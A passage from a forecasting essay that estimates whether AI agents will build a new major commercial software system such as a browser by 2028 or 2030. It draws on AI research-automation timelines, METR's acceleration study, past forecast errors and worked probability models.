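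Amodei's threshold is one of the easier requirements for a new browser to meet. Agents wrote all of SWB and, according to Yang, all of OpenAI's advertising product, while the rest of the industry was still below 90%. A company could also reach a high share of agent-written code entirely through thousands of small changes to old systems.

### The AI Futures Project moves its date to 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. By its definition, SAR arrives roughly when a company would prefer a research team made up only of AI to one made up of the world's best human researchers working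 without AI.

AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts mostly concerned an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that April update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

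In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters expected it in 2027. In less than a year, Kokotajlo went from expecting the easier milestone in late 2029 to expecting the harder one about two years sooner.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the latest move. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was an internal index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The speed-up due to AI is therefore:

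1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues use this figure of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, AI would have made almost no difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

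Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up for each point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
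| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report for their own work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent, because much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. The automation figures are its own, including the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

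Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the update goes a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's article on Amodei was much more cautious in October 2025. Its median for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, though it considered automation before 2029 plausible.

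### Would a superhuman researcher build the browser?

An AI that could replace the best human researchers could presumably write a browser engine, but the browser would still have to win users. If SAR arrives at the end of December 2027 and a company starts a browser the next day, a year of development and six months of steady use would take the project to the end of June 2029. That is too late for the January 2029 reading of Willison's deadline but in time for the later one.

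An AI laboratory with a superhuman researcher would probably use its computing power to build a better researcher, since a new browser engine is worth little to most buyers. The system's skills also may not fully transfer to production software. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* originally defined even the "superhuman coder" by the coding tasks involved in AI research, which include few of the demands of running a product for the public.

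SAR could even prevent the event as defined, because the resolution criteria require experienced browser engineers to direct the work. If AI directed it instead, and did so better, the question would resolve No even though agents had built a browser. A forecaster who takes the 2027 dates seriously may want to count AI systems as experts or drop that criterion.

It seems at least as likely that the event will come before the AI Futures Project's two milestones. Both milestones compare AI working without people to people working without AI, but a company building a product can use people and AI together. A month after Kokotajlo set his requirement for an Automated Coder at one-year tasks, Sumner ported Bun with a model whose horizon was probably far shorter. OpenAI, which still employs engineers, has an advertising product that may already meet every condition except the one-year horizon.

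A deliberate slowdown would delay SAR almost by definition, but a team could keep building a browser with the models it already had.

### How the surveys did

In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it.

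Todd belongs to LEAP, a forecasting panel, and his errors were typical. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them.

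Todd attributes his mistakes partly to his choice of trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. Both compromises were sensible given the uncertainty, but the forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

However, a forecaster can't simply add a fixed correction. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but her median forecast for AI revenue was about $17 billion a year, far below the actual $30.5 billion. She suspects that the survey gave her too low a starting figure, $4.5 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the higher figure would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low.

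### Were demonstrations early and adoption late?

Willison's browser forecast and Amodei's 90% forecast fit well with the idea that demonstrations arrive sooner than forecasters expect while adoption takes longer, but the wider record fits it less well.

| Forecast | What it concerned | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: AI-built browser within three years | Demonstration | A rough version in eleven days | Too late |
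| Cotra: 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | Test result | About 40 hours by November | Too low |
| Cotra: benchmark scores for 2025 | Test result | Lower on almost all | Too high |
| Cotra: $17 billion revenue in 2025 | Spending on AI | $30.5 billion | Too low |
| AI 2027: $38 billion revenue for the top company by September 2026 | Spending on AI | About $65 billion | Too low |
| Amodei: 90% of code in three to six months | Change in how people work | About half at Anthropic after seven months | Too early |
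| Ladybird: alpha in summer 2026 | Finished release | 23 November | Too early |
| Sumner: new Bun on 7 July | Finished release | 20 August | Too early |

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is a measure of adoption. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

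The forecasts that came too early fall into two groups, the first being short-term predictions by people who run AI companies. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists two besides Amodei's. Elon Musk had said that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, and Sam Altman had thought fully autonomous AI would join the workforce that year. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. Discounting their predictions by that modest amount would have worked better than ignoring them altogether.

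The other group is release dates. Kling and Sumner knew their own projects better than any outside forecaster could, but both missed their targets by weeks. Their projects are the closest cases in the table to the event being forecast, but neither had to persuade a million people to use a new browser for six months.

Predictions about how much AI speeds up a whole organisation's work are the hardest to score, because the answer has changed so quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Nine months later, Lifland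 and colleagues calculated from METR's study that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, so a prediction that had looked far too early in February looked slightly too late by November.

Since early 2025, outside forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities and customers' spending on it would grow, while people promising a finished piece of software by a certain date have been too optimistic. This record covers only eight forecasts, and some of the errors share a cause, since better models raise both test scores and revenue. Cisco's rewrite of its old code will be a much larger test of a promised completion date.

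## How can the conditions be combined into a probability by date?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of this event by a given date with a small model of three quantities: when a successful project could start, how long it would take, and how many companies might try.

### The latest possible start

A project can start once agents are good enough for the work, experts are free to lead it and somebody is willing to pay. All three have to be true at the same time, so whichever comes last sets the start date:

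finish date = latest of (agents ready, experts free, buyer willing) + development horizon

Waiting for several things makes a delay more likely than it seems. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a guide by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives the example of two tests that must both finish before a building can open. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the building has a 36% chance of opening on time. A third test with the same chance lowers this to 22%. In one Coast Guard shipbuilding programme, 57 tasks fed into a single delivery date. Even if each task had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the delivery would have had a 56% chance of being on time.

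The agents' part of the formula is a little flexible, because a team can do other preparation while it waits for a better model.

A project that needs at least a year must start no later than the end of 2027 to finish by the end of 2028. As of early December 2026, that leaves less than thirteen months for it to start.

| Time needed | Latest start to finish by the end of 2028 | Latest start to finish by the end of 2030 |
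|---|---|---|
| 12 months | End of December 2027 | End of December 2029 |
| 15 months | End of September 2027 | End of September 2029 |
| 15 months, then six months of steady use | End of March 2027 | End of March 2029 |
| 15 months with a 70% overrun | Already past | Late 2028 |

A model released in 2028 could help a team finish by the end of that year, but it would come too late for a team that had not started. The probability for 2028 therefore depends more on projects already under way than on future models.

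OpenAI's internal product is one candidate. Lopopolo's team began it in August 2025, so it has been in development for over a year. If OpenAI sold a stable version in 2027 and customers came to rely on it, the product could meet every condition. Kitesurf could pass the one-year test from May 2027, though it reuses existing components. Some companies probably have other candidates that nobody outside knows about.

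### Several attempts

Only one project has to succeed. If n projects each have a chance p of success, and their results are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, give a 67% chance of at least one success. Many people would guess lower. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in a passage reproduced by the blog Farnam Street, that people start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little, so they underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen.

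However, the attempts would not be independent, because most would use models from the same few companies and seek money from the same investors. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a shared obstacle that defeats all five, such as agents being unable to maintain a large program for years. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 34%. Doubling the attempts to ten raises it only to 45%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

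Part of that fall occurs because the obstacle also halves each project's own chance of success, from 20% to 10%. To see the effect of correlation alone, suppose each project has a 20% chance once the obstacle is taken into account, which means 40% if the obstacle doesn't appear. The chance of at least one success is then 46%, compared with 67% for independent projects. A forecaster who estimates p from past projects should check whether those projects had already faced the obstacle, to avoid counting it twice.

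Forecasters can also easily count too many attempts. SiliconANGLE's *Inevitable AI Group raises $6M to derail SaaS incumbents* (2026) reports on a venture studio that plans to launch AI-based rivals to established business software. The studio may produce several start-ups, but the $6 million it raised is less than half the cost of the modest commercial system in the earlier example, so most of them would probably be too small to count.

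### A worked example

The formula below treats the quality of agents as a condition that all companies share, and treats experts, funding and timely completion as separate for each company:

probability = a × (1 − (1 − e × b × f)^n)

Every input in the table is illustrative. Each percentage assumes that the conditions above it are met.

| Input | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
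| a: agents are good enough in time | 70% | 90% |
| n: companies with a reason to try | 10 | 10 |
| e: a company has the right experts free in time | 80% | 90% |
| b: it decides to pay for the project | 40% | 60% |
| f: the project reaches a dependable release by the deadline | 25% | 50% |
| Result | 40% | 86% |

The event is a new, major commercial system that agents write under expert oversight over at least a year. For 2028, each company's chance is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 8%. The chance for at least one of ten such companies is 57%, and multiplying by the 70% for agents gives 40%.

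The 70% estimate reflects OpenAI's success with agent-written products and the lack of evidence about how well such software works over several years. The probability of finding enough experts is high because a project seems to need dozens of them at most. The probability of funding is lower because many companies can extend a product they already own instead of funding a new one.

The chance of finishing by the end of 2028 is low because there is little room for delay. A 15-month project that started in July 2027 would finish at the beginning of October 2028, but a 70% overrun would push it to August 2029. By 2030, more companies will have had time to start and to recover from a delay.

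### Which inputs matter most?

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The ranges are also judgement calls, narrower where there is more evidence.

| Input | Range for 2028 | Result | Range for 2030 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents good enough | 50–90% | 28–51% | 75–97% | 72–93% |
| Number of companies | 5–20 | 24–57% | 5–20 | 71–90% |
| Experts free | 60–95% | 32–44% | 70–98% | 81–87% |
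| Company pays | 20–60% | 23–51% | 30–80% | 69–89% |
| Finishes on time | 10–40% | 19–52% | 25–70% | 69–89% |

For 2028, the number of companies and the chance of finishing on time matter most. Looking for projects already under way would improve that forecast more than studying the next benchmark result. The supply of experts matters least for both dates.

By 2030 there are enough attempts that at least one will probably succeed if agents are good enough. Every attempt depends on that same condition, so with a 90% chance that agents are good enough, even a hundred companies could not raise the overall probability of success above 90%.

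Changing one input at a time makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The probability for 2028 is 3% with all five inputs at their low values and 89% with all five at their high values. For 2030, the low values give 18%. Those extremes are unlikely, but several inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction.

The example also assumes that delays at different companies are unrelated. Suppose instead that every company has the same chance of finishing on time, and that this chance is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. The average is still 25%, but the result for 2028 drops from 40% to 33%.

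### How the definition changes the result

Different definitions can change the answer more than any single input.

| What counts | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A new browser engine that meets the six criteria proposed earlier | 3% | 17% |
| Any new major system, if outsiders can confirm the agents' share of the code | 32% | 81% |
| Any new major system that took at least a year | 40% | 86% |
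| The same without the one-year rule | 58% | 89% |
| The same, with an even chance that OpenAI's advertising product already counts | 79% | 95% |
| Ports too, counting only newly written code | Already happened | Already happened |

The browser figures assume only three companies would consider such a project, because a new engine is hard to sell. They also use lower chances of funding (20% and 30%) and of finishing on time (10% and 25%), since the criteria require a million users for six months. The second row assumes three in four companies would publish enough about who wrote their code.

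Dropping the one-year rule raises the 2028 figure most because a company could then start and finish in 2028. The example therefore raises the chance of finishing on time from 25% to 50% for 2028, compared with 50% to 70% for 2030.

The advertising product makes a large difference because it already has customers, so the main doubt is its size. The even chance in the table is a placeholder until OpenAI says how much code the product contains.

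The one-year rule could also distort the strict figure for 2030. If agents became so fast that half of the successful projects took less than a year, the figure would fall from 86% to 69%, even though agents would be better at building software.

### Where such forecasts go wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages. Trump went on to win the nomination. In a 2016 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, called the error in this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". He pointed out that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

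The main problem was that the stages were not independent. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of surviving the fifth should rise. Likewise, a company that has recruited experts and run a successful trial is more likely than others to fund the whole software project. If each of the three starting conditions had a 60% chance, treating them as independent would give GAO's 22% for all three. But if capable agents raised the chance of finding experts to 90%, and having both raised the chance of finding a buyer to 85%, the chance of all three would be 46%.

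Yudkowsky also warned that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages produces a lower answer. In the worked example, splitting the 25% chance of finishing on time into four stages at 70% each would change little, because together they give 24%. Splitting it into eight stages at 70% would lower the forecast for 2028 from 40% to 12%, even with no change to the project.

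Some people dispute that the method itself is at fault. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of whether cryonics would work was one of those Yudkowsky criticized, replied that he had used conditional probabilities. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down this way all the time.

People can also make the opposite mistake, and often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, as Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) note in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Tversky and Kahneman thought this helped to explain why plans for new products are too optimistic, since each step looks likely on its own. A manager planning one project is probably more prone to overestimate, while a sceptic with a long list of obstacles is more prone to underestimate, the error Yudkowsky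 described. It makes sense to use a few broad conditions and estimate each as if the earlier ones had already come true.

Forecasters also forget routes that are not on their list. In *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people who saw a diagram of the ways a system can fail hardly noticed when branches were missing. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that people gave too little of the missing branches' probability to an "all other causes" category, partly because they could not easily think of examples.

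The worked example leaves out several routes. An unknown start-up might succeed, a company might turn a port into a substantially new product, or a business might adopt a system that began as a free project. If these routes together had a 10% chance by the end of 2028, independently of the ten companies, the total would rise from 40% to 46%. Given the fault-tree results, a first guess at their combined chance is likely to be too low.

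Demonstrations cause a different problem called anchoring, in which people adjust their estimates too little from the first number they hear. Rašić's agent produced a usable browser in seven weeks, so a forecaster who starts from that figure might guess that a commercial one would take six months. Starting from Ladybird's four years to an alpha release leads to a much later date. Neither figure is a good reference on its own, because Rašić didn't need to win users or protect their passwords, and Ladybird's developers had strong coding agents only towards the end.

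Forecasters can also change the definition once they know what happened. A sceptic might add a requirement after each success, or an enthusiast might start counting ports of existing software. Willison handled this fairly well, because he announced the change to his browser forecast and his earlier wording remained online. Anyone who revises a forecast can do the same and keep scoring the original question alongside the new one.

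A careful model can still be inaccurate. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a simulation of a construction project for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which was due to finish on 29 August 2011. The simulation gave less than a 1% chance of finishing even by 20 October. The department accepted the building on 14 December, so the project was late, as predicted, but it finished earlier than in at least 90% of the simulated outcomes. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* similarly warns forecasters against relying on clever models that leave little room for judgement. These are good reasons to treat the software forecast of 40% as a range from perhaps 25% to 60%.

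### Signs that should change the estimate

New evidence should change a forecast by an amount that depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses the standard rule for this, which works with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3. Suppose a sign is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen by the end of 2028 as if it won't. Its likelihood ratio is then 2, and seeing it raises the odds to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. The ratios below are rough judgements, and each result assumes that only that sign has appeared.

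| Sign | Direction | Likelihood ratio | New chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sells a stable version of its internal product | Up | 10 | 87% |
| By mid-2027 a company announces a new major system with a budget, expert leaders and a 2028 release date | Up | 2 | 57% |
| Kitesurf leaves beta by May 2027 | Up | 1.5 | 50% |
| Ladybird reaches a stable release in 2027 | Up | 1.3 | 46% |
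| Agents build another browser or compiler in a few days as a demonstration | None | 1 | 40% |
| Model prices triple, or investors stay away for a year | Down | 0.7 | 32% |
| A serious security breach leads large customers to refuse agent-written software | Down | 0.5 | 25% |
| Nobody outside the companies knows of a suitable project by the end of 2027 | Down | 0.4 | 21% |

Agents have already shown that they can write such programs quickly, so another demonstration would be about equally likely either way and has a ratio of 1. A demonstration of something new, such as an agent-written system that resisted months of attacks by outside security researchers, would have a higher ratio.

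Willison found that one of his more complicated web applications failed in Ladybird's alpha because the browser lacked a single function, a gap the developers had already marked in their code. Agents can probably add missing functions quickly, so a large fall in the number of such gaps would be weak evidence about a release date. A fall in crashes and security flaws among real users would be better evidence. Kling has invited security researchers to attack the alpha, so evidence about security flaws could appear in 2027.

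Multiplying the ratios for several signs is valid only if the signs are independent once the outcome is known. For example, one powerful new model might both help Kitesurf leave beta and persuade another company to announce a project. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 would raise the estimate to 67%, but this would partly count the same model twice. Treating the announcement as the only new evidence would give 57%, so around 60% seems reasonable.
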